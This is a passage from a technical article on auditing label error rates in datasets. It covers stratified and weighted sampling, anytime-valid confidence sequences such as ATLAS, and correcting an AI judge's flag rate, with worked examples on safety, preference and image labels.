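The standard error falls to 0.40 points. About 620 checks allocated this way give the same precision as 1,000 drawn at random. The routine stratum still receives most of the checks because a small mistake in estimating the error rate for 90% of the labels affects the overall estimate more than a large mistake for 2% of them.

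Splitting the checks equally among strata can be worse than not stratifying. In the example, 333 checks per stratum would give a standard error of 0.52 points. Choi, Kuai and colleagues found a much larger loss of precision in simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). They stratified the answers by the model's stated confidence, which put most of them in one or two strata. With 200 checks, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 points for an equal split, 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for Neyman's rule with the true rates. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

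### Strata for alignment labels

A stratum is useful if the auditor can define it before checking any labels and its error rate differs clearly from the others. Grouping labels by whether an AI model disagrees with them often meets both conditions. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an audit of AI-generated product labels, the validation process agreed with 88.9% of the labels. The error rate was 2.37% among those labels and 66.8% among the labels it disagreed with. At these rates, an auditor using Neyman's rule would need about 59% fewer checks than with a simple random sample to estimate the overall error rate with the same precision.

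A flagging method can pick out error-prone labels and still save few checks. The preference pairs that Song and colleagues flagged in HH had more than twice the usual fault rate. But they made up only 5.3% of the data, so treating them as a separate stratum would save about 2% of the checks.

Labels can also be grouped by whether annotators agreed. In *SynthAVE*, the audit overturned none of the sampled labels with unanimous agreement and 4% of those with mixed agreement. Unanimous labels still need checks, because annotators can make the same mistake. The published confidence interval for the whole dataset seems to have been calculated as if unanimous labels contained no errors. If the checkers examined 100 unanimous labels, as the published totals suggest, the error rate among all unanimous labels could still be as high as 3%, which would add about one percentage point to the overall rate.

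Auditors can also sample "safe" and "unsafe" labels separately. Any error among the "safe" labels is a missed harm, the more dangerous kind of error, so separate sampling lets auditors bound missed harms separately from false alarms. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposed a related design for social media, which uses a trained classifier to define the strata, to estimate how much of the harmful content moderators catch. For preference labels, splitting the sample by whether the first or second answer was chosen is useless if the answers are in random order.

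In *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025), an AI model marked 19,405 research records as relevant to the paper's topic or not, and a reviewer who couldn't see its verdicts checked 1,000 of them. Veskoukis and Kalles stratified the records by source database and allocated the checks proportionally. This split was less informative than one by verdict, because about 5.9% of the model's "relevant" verdicts were wrong, compared with only 0.9% of its "not relevant" ones. Stratifying by verdict and using Neyman's rule would have saved about a fifth of the checks.

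Policy categories, suppliers and languages are natural strata because labels within each group can share a source of error, such as the same rules, the same training or a shortage of fluent annotators. Whether a label came from an AI or a person also matters, because an AI annotator may repeat one mistake across thousands of similar texts, while a team of people makes more varied mistakes. The auditor may also want separate results for these groups, even if their error rates turn out to be similar.

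Lin and colleagues grouped their Kenyan wildlife records by submitted species and camera station, because errors clustered at particular stations. Their method, which also adjusts the allocation during the audit, took a median of 603 checks to reach the target precision, compared with 814 when it drew records at random. The saving was much smaller on other datasets:

| Labels | Strata | Checks saved | Source of the figure |
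|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*: products | Agreement or disagreement | 59% | Calculated from published rates |
| Lin and colleagues: Kenyan wildlife | Species and camera station | 26% | Replayed audits |
| Choi and colleagues: GPT-5.5's answers | Model's confidence, proportional allocation | 21% | Simulated audits and a calculated random sample |
| Veskoukis and Kalles: research records | AI model's verdict | 20% | Calculated from published rates |
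| Lin and colleagues: CIFAR-10N, crowd-labelled images | Submitted label | 19% | Replayed audits |
| ReImageNet, relabelled images | Submitted label | 9% | Replayed audits |
| CleanCoNLL, names in news text | Submitted label | 4% | Replayed audits |
| Song and colleagues: HH preference pairs | Flagged or not | 2% | Calculated from published rates |

The figures calculated from published rates are best cases, since they assume that the auditor knows each stratum's error rate beforehand.

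Combining all of these characteristics would produce hundreds of tiny strata, most of them of little use. Barnett (2021) tested this in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned, using an invented set of video views of which 0.2% broke the rules. With 4,000 checks, the standard error was 0.071 percentage points for a simple random sample, 0.054 with five strata, and 0.052 with nine.

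Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a similar limit on three preference datasets. They estimated how often people preferred a given answer rather than how often labels were wrong, but the sampling problem is the same. With a budget of a quarter of each dataset, sampling without strata produced 7% to 62% more squared error than sampling within ten bands of an AI judge's score. When they reduced the budget to 100 labels on HelpSteer3, which has four task groups, five bands per group worked better than ten, which created 40 strata and left 30 of them with only two labels each.

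### Minimum sizes for small strata

Neyman's rule minimises the uncertainty about the overall error rate, so it assigns few checks to a small stratum, however dangerous its errors are. In the example, it gives the severe-harm stratum 47 checks. If the checker finds five errors, the upper bound on the stratum's error rate is 21% at 95% confidence. Even if the checker found none, the bound would still be about 6%.

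The auditor should therefore decide what bound on the error rate each important stratum needs, set a minimum number of checks to support it, and apply Neyman's rule to the rest of the budget. Suppose the minimum for severe harm is 200. The routine and disputed strata then receive 589 and 211 checks. If the checker finds 20 errors among the 200 severe labels, the upper bound on that stratum's error rate is about 14%. The standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.40 to 0.43 percentage points, well below the 0.51 of a simple random sample. To support a stricter bound, such as at most 1% of the 2,000 severe labels being wrong, the checker would have to examine 277 of them and find no errors.

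If all three bounds must hold together, the auditor again divides the permitted 5% risk of failure among them. With 6 errors in the routine sample, 42 in the disputed sample and 20 in the severe sample, the bounds become 2.3%, 26.5% and 15.5%. Weighting them by stratum size gives a bound of 4.5% for the whole set.

This bound is valid, but a simple random sample of 1,000 labels with 27 errors would give a tighter one, 3.7%. The stratified bound is looser because adding the separate bounds allows for bad luck in all three strata at once, which is very unlikely. The stratified standard error suggests a bound of about 3.4%, but that calculation assumes a bell curve, which is doubtful when the sample from the largest stratum contains only six errors. Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to give a margin without this assumption, and *CleanScore* (2026) derives a similar one for benchmark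 audits. In this example, the margin is about 5 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to be useful. The 38% saving therefore applies only to estimating the rate. An auditor who needs a strict bound on the whole set may gain nothing from strata without a better method, such as the confidence sequences in the next section.

### Results without the weights

An auditor who checks some strata more heavily and then divides all the errors by all the checks will report the wrong error rate. With the split of 702, 251 and 47 checks, the auditor would expect to find about 7 + 50 + 5 = 62 errors, or 6.2% of the sample, while the true rate is 2.7%. The disputed labels make up 8% of the dataset but 25% of the sample, so their errors count about three times as much as they should.

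*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports both figures for a real audit. An AI model had labelled each task in CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce software vulnerabilities, as having consistent or inconsistent materials. Two rounds of labelling agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers who couldn't see the labels re-examined 90 of these, checking a larger share of the tasks marked as inconsistent. They found two wrong labels, both among the 25 tasks sampled from a stratum of 149. The unweighted error rate is 2/90, or 2.2%. The weighted rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, which corresponds to about 12 wrong labels.

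The weighted figure is the better estimate, but it is very uncertain. The 1,134 tasks marked as consistent received only 40 checks, which found no errors, so these tasks added nothing to the estimate. Ding and Wu point out that 40 clean checks give an upper bound of about 7.5% on the error rate in that stratum, which would allow up to 85 wrong labels. Proportional allocation would have given the stratum 73 checks and a bound of about 4%, but left fewer checks for the inconsistent tasks, where both errors were found.

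### Estimating the stratum rates in advance

Neyman's rule requires knowing the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. Estimates are easiest to get from earlier audits. According to Barnett, YouTube recalculated its sample sizes every day from the violation rates of the previous 90 days.

Rough guesses of the error rates are usually good enough. If the routine labels in the example had an error rate of 3% instead of 1%, the split of 702, 251 and 47 would give a standard error of 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for the best possible split.

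Badly underestimating how much people's verdicts vary within a stratum can make an estimate much less accurate. Liu and colleagues also allocated checks using an AI judge's confidence, expecting people's verdicts to vary little where the judge was sure. They estimated how often the cited evidence supported the answer for 19 question-answering systems. Compared with proportional allocation, this method reduced the squared error by up to 50%, but it increased the error by 72% for one system. The judge was almost certain about that system's highest-scoring answers, so their stratum received 5 checks instead of 25, even though people had found only 77% of those answers supported.

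An auditor without past data can estimate each stratum's standard deviation from a small pilot sample, but the estimate will be zero if the pilot finds no errors. If 1% of routine labels are wrong, a pilot of ten will contain no errors 90% of the time. Neyman's rule would then assign no further checks to the routine labels, which make up 90% of the dataset. Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half an error and half a correct label to each pilot, so that no errors in ten becomes an estimated error rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. If pilots of ten found 0, 2 and 1 errors in the three strata, the auditor would divide the remaining 970 checks into about 798, 143 and 29.

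Pooling the pilot with the later checks can bias the result. A stratum whose pilot happens to contain few errors receives fewer further checks, so the lucky pilot keeps a large weight in its average. A stratum with an unlucky pilot receives more checks, which dilute the bad luck. Choi and colleagues prevent this by counting the pilot's errors as they are and using the later checks to estimate only the labels outside it:

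p̂_h = [k_pilot + (N_h − m_h) × p̂_later] / N_h

Here m_h is the number of pilot checks and p̂_later is the error rate in the later checks. In the example, this gives a standard error of about 0.43 points.

The correction can increase error because the pilot contributes almost nothing to the final estimate in a large stratum. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of their budget on pilots and found that this estimator had about 19% more squared error than a single proportional sample, even when the final allocation was also proportional. Pooling often reduced the error for the question-answering systems, but with allocations learned from the pilot, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. In eight comparisons on preference data, allocations learned from a pilot never clearly beat proportional allocation.

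Proportional allocation with minimum sample sizes is a sensible default for a first audit, whose results can guide the next one. The allocation can't depend on the final results unless the method allows for it. *CleanScore* requires the auditor to use pilot data to set any unequal allocation, while *TS-Neyman* describes a method that adjusts the allocation as results arrive.

### Giving serious errors more weight

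Besides setting separate limits for serious and minor errors, an auditor can assign each kind of error a severity weight and estimate the weighted total. If all errors in stratum h have weight c_h, Neyman's rule becomes

n_h proportional to N_h × c_h × S_h

Suppose an error in the severe-harm stratum counts ten times as much as any other. The 1,000 checks then divide into about 493, 176 and 331, with the 331 going to the severe-harm stratum. That stratum accounts for 7% of the errors but 44% of the weighted total. If the checker finds 33 errors among those 331 labels, the upper bound on the stratum's error rate is about 13%. The standard error of the overall unweighted error rate is 0.47 percentage points, still slightly lower than for a simple random sample.

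Lin and colleagues weighted errors unequally because of their financial consequences. Landowners in Kenya may receive payments based on the diversity of species on their land, so recording a cow as a lion matters more than confusing two common antelopes. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and the corrected ones gave 4.94. Across five such scores on four datasets, directing checks towards the errors with the greatest effect on the score required 36% to 71% fewer checks than random sampling.

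The ten-to-one ratio in the example is a value judgment, and a different ratio would change both the allocation and the result. The auditor should set the weights before sampling and also report the unweighted error rate, since a severity-weighted total doesn't show what share of the labels is wrong.

### A separate probability for each label

Instead of forming strata, an auditor can give every label its own chance of selection, for example a higher one if a model doubts the label. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator then divides each error found by the probability that the label would enter the sample:

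p̂ = (1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i, summed over the checked labels

Here y_i is 1 if label i is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and π_i is its probability of selection. A sampled error that had a 1-in-10 chance of selection counts as 10 errors, and one that had a 1-in-500 chance counts as 500. Stratified sampling is the special case in which π_i = n_h/N_h for every label in stratum h.

Averaged over all possible samples, label i contributes π_i × y_i/π_i = y_i, so the estimate is correct on average even if the model is wrong about which labels are doubtful. This works only if π_i is above zero for every label, because no weight can make up for a label that can't enter the sample. If the auditor in the example skipped the routine stratum because the model flagged no problems there, the estimated error rate would be 1.8% on average instead of 2.7%, however many of the other labels the checker examined. The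 probabilities must also be known. If a checker simply picks labels that look suspicious, nobody can calculate the weights.

Online platforms use this kind of sampling to measure how much harmful content people see. Facebook (2019) made a post's chance of selection proportional to its views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system sets an item's chance of selection by multiplying its views by a risk score from a safety model, plus a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. It gives items without a score a typical one, so new content isn't left out. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

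For a label audit, the risk score would estimate the chance that a label is wrong, and a severity weight could replace the number of views. The auditor shouldn't make selection depend too strongly on the score, because very unequal probabilities let a few low-risk items dominate the result. If a label with a 1-in-10,000 chance of selection is selected and turns out to be wrong, it adds 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate of a 100,000-label set. In a simulation with 10,000 checks, Dobi and colleagues found that using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by a further 15% or so, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

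Lin and colleagues guard against this by drawing part of the sample evenly from all the remaining labels and the rest by Neyman's rule. They also tested an earlier method that selects records in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong. On the Kenyan data, most of its runs failed to reach the target precision within 5,000 checks, while a related method that sampled evenly needed a median of 2,016.

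## Can an audit stop early without losing its guarantee?

An auditor can stop whenever the results look good enough if the audit uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals designed for repeated checks. At 95% confidence, the chance that even one interval in the series misses the true error rate is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks and whatever the reason for stopping. The ordinary intervals in the earlier sections are valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand.

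### What repeated looks do to a 95% bound

Suppose exactly 1% of a large set of labels are wrong. An auditor recalculates the exact 95% upper bound after every check and stops as soon as it falls below 1%, which would be a false result. With no errors, that happens at 299 checks. With one error it happens at 473, and so on through the sample sizes given earlier. The binomial formula, applied from one stopping point to the next, gives the chance that the auditor has stopped wrongly:

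| Checks so far | Errors allowed at that point | Chance of a false "below 1%" by then |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 12.8% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 16.0% |

The risk keeps growing because every check gives the auditor another chance to stop at a lucky moment. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) reports 10,000 simulations of the same problem with coin flips. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) discusses that experiment and notes that the chance of a miss grows to 100% if the monitoring never ends. Even without a written stopping rule, an auditor who stops at 299 clean checks but would have carried on after an error has the same inflated risk.

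### Betting against each error rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from imaginary bets. For every candidate error rate m, the auditor plays a separate game, starting with 1 unit of money and betting on each label before the checker examines it. After t checks, the wealth in that game is

wealth = Π [1 + λ_i (X_i − m)], multiplied over i = 1, …, t

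X_i is 1 if label i is wrong and 0 otherwise. The stake λ_i may depend on earlier results but not on label i. A negative stake is a bet that errors are rarer than m. If the true error rate is m, X_i − m averages zero, so no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. If the true error rate is lower than m, a sensible negative stake makes the wealth grow in the long run.

With a stake of −0.5 in every game, a correct label multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5m and a wrong one by 0.5 + 0.5m. If the first four labels are correct, correct, wrong and correct, three of the games go like this:

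| Candidate rate | After 1 (correct) | After 2 (correct) | After 3 (wrong) | After 4 (correct) | Wealth reaches 20, if no more errors turn up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 1.010 | 0.510 | 0.513 | at check 739 |
| 5% | 1.025 | 1.051 | 0.552 | 0.565 | at check 149 |
| 20% | 1.100 | 1.210 | 0.726 | 0.799 | at check 38 |

The auditor excludes a candidate once its wealth reaches 20. This rule relies on an inequality from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. In a fair game where wealth starts at 1 and never falls below zero, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If players cashed out on reaching 20 and more than 5% of them got there, their winnings alone would push the average payout above 1, which a fair game doesn't allow. The game for the true error rate is fair, so with at least 95% probability the auditor never excludes that rate. In this example, wealth is always higher for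 higher candidate rates, so the remaining rates run from zero up to a bound. An auditor who also wants a lower bound plays a second set of games with positive stakes and raises the threshold in both sets to 40.

The size of the stake determines how well the audit tolerates errors. Against a candidate error rate of 1%, the largest possible stake is −1/0.99. With that stake, the auditor's wealth reaches 20 after 299 clean checks, the same number the fixed-sample rule requires, but a single error reduces it permanently to zero. With a stake of −0.5, the auditor needs 601 clean checks, and each error adds 138 checks. Wald's accept-or-reject test amounts to one such game against a single candidate.

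### From urns and elections to accounts

A real set of labels is finite, so the error rate among the unchecked labels changes as the checker works through it. A candidate error rate of 1% means 10 wrong labels in a set of 1,000. If the first 100 checks find four of them, the other 900 labels would contain six if the candidate is correct, so the auditor must settle the next bet against a rate of 0.67%.

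*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) provides the same kind of guarantee with a different method. The auditor starts with a working prior, a probability for each possible number of wrong labels, and updates it after every check. The auditor rules out a number once its probability has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value. For the true number, the ratio of the starting probability to the current one behaves like wealth in a fair game, so the 95% guarantee holds even if the prior was badly wrong. In one run with an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls, 61 draws were enough to conclude that most were green.

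A poor prior still increases the number of checks an auditor needs. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest giving every possible error rate equal probability when the auditor has no idea of the truth. With that prior, an auditor of a large set needs 984 clean checks to exclude an error rate of 1%. With a prior whose mean is about 1% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 100), the auditor needs 472. Ryu and Wornell (2024), in *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors*, later gave a method for sampling without replacement that always produces tighter intervals than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method.

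Election officials use related methods in risk-limiting audits, which cap the chance that a check of the ballots fails to correct a wrong reported outcome. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) compares them with financial audits. In both, most errors are zero or small but a few can be large, which makes standard approximations very inaccurate.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the betting approach to company accounts, where the auditor wants to know what share of the money is misstated. The auditor draws transactions with probability proportional to their value, and can use an AI model's predictions in two ways. One is to draw suspect transactions more often, which works well only if the auditor knows how accurate the predictions are. The other is to correct each result in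 proportion to how closely past predictions have tracked the findings. This correction is safe with a model of unknown quality because it shrinks towards zero if the predictions are useless. In simulations, audits with better predictions needed fewer checks.

### How ATLAS chooses and weighs each check

Lin and colleagues designed their method, ATLAS, for labels. For an ordinary error rate, it works as follows:

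1. Divide the labels into strata by submitted label and, where useful, by other recorded details.
2. From the checks so far, predict the error rate e_g of the unchecked labels in each stratum g. Adding the predicted errors to those already found gives a provisional rate θ̂ for the whole set.
3. Pick a stratum at random with probability π_g = 0.3 × M_g/ΣM + 0.7 × M_g s_g/Σ(M s), where M_g is the number of unchecked labels and s_g = √[e_g(1 − e_g)]. Then draw one of its unchecked labels at random.
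4. Record the verdict X and calculate Z = θ̂ + [M_g/(N π_g)] × (X − e_g).
5. Settle the bets with Z in place of X, exclude the candidates whose wealth has reached the threshold, and stop when the interval is narrow enough.

The first term in step 3 is a floor that gives every unchecked label some chance of selection, even if few errors are expected in its stratum. The second term is Neyman's rule with predicted error rates.

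The set in the previous section's example has 90,000 routine labels, 8,000 that differ from a model's label and 2,000 about severe harm. If the predicted error rates are 1%, 20% and 10%, the provisional rate is 2.7%, and the next check has a 20% chance of coming from the differing labels. A wrong label from that stratum gives Z = 34.8%, and a correct one gives −5.3%. Z averages exactly 2.7% across all the strata if the predictions are right, even though neither of these values is a believable error rate. If 30% of the differing labels are in fact wrong, the average of Z rises to 3.5%, which is then the true rate for the whole set. A bad prediction therefore can't bias the result and only slows the audit down, by making Z more variable.

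To weight errors by how serious they are, the auditor replaces X with an entry from a matrix D. The entry D_rs, between 0 and 1, is the penalty for a label submitted as r that the checker finds to be s. For a plain error rate, every mistake has a penalty of 1. For safety labels, an auditor might set the penalty at 1 for weapon instructions marked "safe" and at 0.1 for a recipe marked "unsafe". Step 3 then favours strata in which the penalty is hard to predict, and the audit bounds the average penalty per label.

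### What ATLAS saved, and where it didn't

Lin and colleagues replayed audits of four datasets whose corrected labels were known, using 100 random orders for each dataset. The target was a margin of 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The table gives the median number of checks. The first five methods allow stopping at any time, with a limit of 5,000 checks, and the last two require a fixed sample size.

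| Method | Kenyan wildlife | CIFAR-10N (images) | ReImageNet (images) | CleanCoNLL (news text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS with uniform draws | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions correct the result | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions steer the draws | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, working prior | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
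| Normal interval, true variance known | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |
| Serfling's inequality | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |

On the 33,403 Kenyan labels, ATLAS needed fewer checks than even the normal interval, which has no protection against repeated looks. This was possible because some of the 46 submitted species labels were much more reliable than others, and the predictions soon reflected the difference. When the researchers replaced the predictions with a constant 50%, the median rose to about 2,450 checks. Most of the saving therefore comes from step 4, which cuts the median from 2,450 to 814 with uniform draws. Choosing which labels to check, instead of drawing them uniformly, lowers it further to 603. The researchers used camera stations to define strata only for the separate diversity score, so the stations didn't affect this result. The comparison with 4,021 somewhat overstates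 ATLAS's advantage, because the table leaves out Ryu and Wornell's tighter method.

ATLAS did less well on ReImageNet, where the normal interval needed roughly half as many checks. The dataset's 30,908 labels fall into 964 classes, about 32 per class, so a few hundred checks give little information about any one class. On CleanCoNLL, one version of Shekhar and colleagues' method had a lower median than ATLAS, 233 checks against 281. But a quarter of its runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks, while every ATLAS run succeeded. The normal interval needed 119 checks on the same data, but this result is of little practical use. Only 1.2% of those labels are wrong, so about a quarter of samples that size would contain no errors, and the formula breaks down when a sample has none.

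Misleading predictions can make ATLAS slower than uniform draws. With badly overconfident predictions, it needed 1,260 checks on the Kenyan data, while uniform draws with the same predictions needed 883. When the researchers reversed the ranking of the strata throughout the audit, so that ATLAS kept sampling from the wrong strata, the median was 4,441 checks and 35 of the 100 runs didn't finish. Reversing the ranking for only the first 100 checks still made ATLAS 17% slower than uniform draws.

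The intervals should contain the truth at every check in at least 95.5% of runs. For the Kenyan error rate, they did so in 94 of 100 runs with ATLAS and 98 of 100 with uniform draws. Both results are consistent with the guarantee. The worst result was 89 of 100, for uniform draws on an accuracy score for CleanCoNLL. If the guarantee holds, a single test would produce a result this low at most about 0.5% of the time. The same table has 15 results for ATLAS and its variants, so the chance that at least one is this low is at most about 8%. Bad luck is a plausible explanation, but the software for that score should be rechecked.

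The researchers also tested whether it helps to choose labels to check by how much an error would change the score, as well as by how likely an error is. For the Kenyan diversity score, with a margin of 5% of its value, choosing labels uniformly at random took 2,550 checks. Choosing them by uncertainty about the labels alone took 1,913, and also accounting for the effect on the score took 1,625. For the average accuracy of the three worst classes in CIFAR-10N, the same three methods took 6,550, 6,188 and 3,850 checks. Accounting for the effect on the score helped much more there because that score depends on only three of the ten classes.

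### A cheaper version without the guarantee

For the diversity score, Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian model that assumes related strata have related errors. After every 25 checks, the model uses its current probability estimates to fill in the unchecked labels 400 times and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95.5% of these scores form the interval. Audits using this model stopped after a median of 250 checks, compared with 1,625 for the guaranteed version.

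When the audits stopped, 96 of the 100 intervals contained the true score, but every interval up to that point contained it in only 71 runs. Stopping early would be safe if every audit followed the tested stopping rule on data like these, but not if a manager read the interim figures and halted the audit when the budget ran out. The method also doesn't guarantee the same 96% coverage on another dataset.

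### The price of being free to stop

To exclude an error rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the betting method with a stake of −0.5 needs more checks than a fixed sample with the same number of errors:

| Errors found | Sample size fixed in advance | Stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 601 |
| 1 | 473 | 739 |
| 2 | 628 | 877 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,291 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 1,981 |

The percentage of extra checks falls from 101% to 17% down the table. However, an auditor with a fixed sample has to pick one row before seeing any labels. Someone who expects an error rate of about 0.5% might choose 1,693 checks, which would succeed 77% of the time at that rate. The betting audit would take about 1,940 checks on average, but it can continue until it succeeds. If the error rate is actually 0.1%, the betting audit takes about 700 checks, while the fixed plan still takes 1,693. An auditor who had known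 the rate was 0.1% could have fixed the sample at 473 and succeeded 92% of the time. The betting audit's extra checks are therefore worthwhile mainly when the auditor has little idea how accurate the contractor's labels will be.

On the Kenyan data, ATLAS without useful predictions needed about 2,450 checks to estimate a rate, 65% more than the 1,481 needed with the normal interval. Howard and colleagues found that one of their general-purpose sequences stayed less than twice as wide as the normal interval while the sample size varied 100,000-fold. A sequence twice as wide can still need about four times as many checks to match the normal interval's width.

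Intervals that stay valid however long an audit continues are wider than a label audit needs, because no label audit continues forever. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) gives narrower intervals by limiting when the audit can stop. The auditor chooses a first and a last look, for example at 500 and 2,000 checks, and may stop anywhere in between. One version keeps the intervals fairly narrow for most of that range, and another keeps them wider early on so that they can be narrower at the end. These versions correspond to the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming designs, respectively, which allow a few planned looks at the data. The guarantee is a large-sample approximation, so the method is a poor choice for a set in which 500 checks might find only two or three errors.

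### Preference and safety labels

None of the four datasets in the ATLAS experiments contains preference or safety labels. The mathematics still applies to such labels, because it requires only a fixed set of labels, known selection probabilities and a verdict on each label drawn. The number of checks saved depends on how unevenly the errors are spread.

Safety labels look promising because their policy categories can serve as strata and the matrix can give missed harms more weight. Preference labels have fewer obvious strata. The closest precedent is CIFAR-10N, where the researchers formed strata from the submitted label and whether two other annotators had agreed with it. A preference dataset with several annotators per pair could use the same design, although the published numbers of checks don't include the additional annotations.

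The replayed audits were also simpler than a real one. Lin and colleagues treated the expert labels as correct, and in their replays each verdict arrived before the next draw. A panel that meets weekly would return its verdicts in groups. The guarantee would still hold if the auditor fixed the selection probabilities for a whole group before seeing any of its verdicts, then settled the bets in the order of the draws. But the predictions would improve more slowly, and nobody has measured how much of the saving would remain.

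The 2-point target is also a limitation, because a developer who must keep errors below 1% needs a much tighter bound. At such low error rates, auditors would find no errors in most strata for hundreds of checks, so they would have little data to base the predictions on.

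## How far can an AI judge replace human checkers?

An AI judge can review all 40,000 labels for much less than experts would charge, but the share it flags as wrong is usually a poor estimate of the error rate. When errors are rare, most of the labels it flags may be correct. Human checks on a random sample can remove this bias. Whether the judge then reduces the number of checks needed depends on how the auditor uses its verdicts. In the example below, the classic correction needs more than twice as many human checks as an audit without the judge, while using the verdicts to choose which labels people check saves almost three-quarters of the human checks.

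### Why the judge's count is biased

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of wrong labels it catches, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of correct labels it passes. If the error rate is p, the share of labels the judge rejects is

r = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Suppose 3% of the 40,000 labels are wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It catches 1,080 of the 1,200 wrong labels but also rejects 1,940 of the 38,800 correct ones. In total it rejects 3,020 labels, or 7.55%, and only 36% of these are wrong. Running the judge on more labels doesn't help, because false alarms grow in proportion.

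The raw count can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when the true error rate is above (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 33% for this judge. Few label sets have that many errors, so in an audit the raw count will normally be too high.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

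p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0255/0.85, or 3%.

The estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity the auditor assumes. If the auditor assumes 94% instead of 95%, the estimate falls from 3% to 1.8%. At 96% it rises to 4.1%, and at 92% it is negative. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 3.4%. Specificity has the larger effect because 97% of the labels are correct. One percentage point of specificity corresponds to 388 labels, almost a third of the number of wrong ones, while one point of sensitivity corresponds to 12.

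An auditor needs to know the judge's specificity more precisely when errors are rarer. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within 1 point takes human verdicts on about 1,800 correct labels, and the corrected error rate would then be uncertain by about 1.1 points. If people checked 1,800 random labels without the judge, the margin would be 0.8 points.

### Including the uncertainty about the judge

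The labels that both people and the judge examine form the calibration sample, from which the auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. It is based on the variance

Var(p̂) ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where the judge reads n labels, and the calibration sample contains m₀ correct labels and m₁ wrong ones. Cheap verdicts from the judge reduce the first term, but only more human checks reduce the other two.

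Suppose people check 1,000 random labels and find 30 wrong, and the judge performs on them as in the example. An interval for the error rate that ignores the uncertainty about the judge would run from about 2.7% to 3.3%. Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 1.3% to 4.7%. The exact interval from the human checks alone runs from 2.0% to 4.3%, which is narrower than Lee and colleagues' interval.

Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They used a random tenth of the votes for calibration and estimated each model's share of wins in the rest. Over 100 random splits, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true share 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

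The correction can also make a ranking less accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores ranked the six models correctly in 86% of the splits, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With the calibration share increased to 40%, the corrected scores ranked them correctly in 75% of the splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores. A developer who ranks contractors by error rates corrected with small calibration samples runs the same risk.

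To make the intervals shorter, Lee and colleagues propose adapting the mix of correct and wrong examples in the calibration sample. The auditor starts with a pilot of, say, ten of each, estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and divides the remaining budget so that

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

In the example, the rule gives about nine correct labels for every wrong one. Splitting the sample equally would give about 1.8 times the variance. But a simple random sample, with 32 correct labels for every wrong one, does slightly better than the rule, because the rule is an approximation that works less well when r is far from the true error rate.

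The rule also requires wrong labels, which can't be identified without checking. At a 3% error rate, finding ten for the pilot takes about 333 random checks, which already provide a direct estimate of the error rate.

### When the correction beats human checks alone

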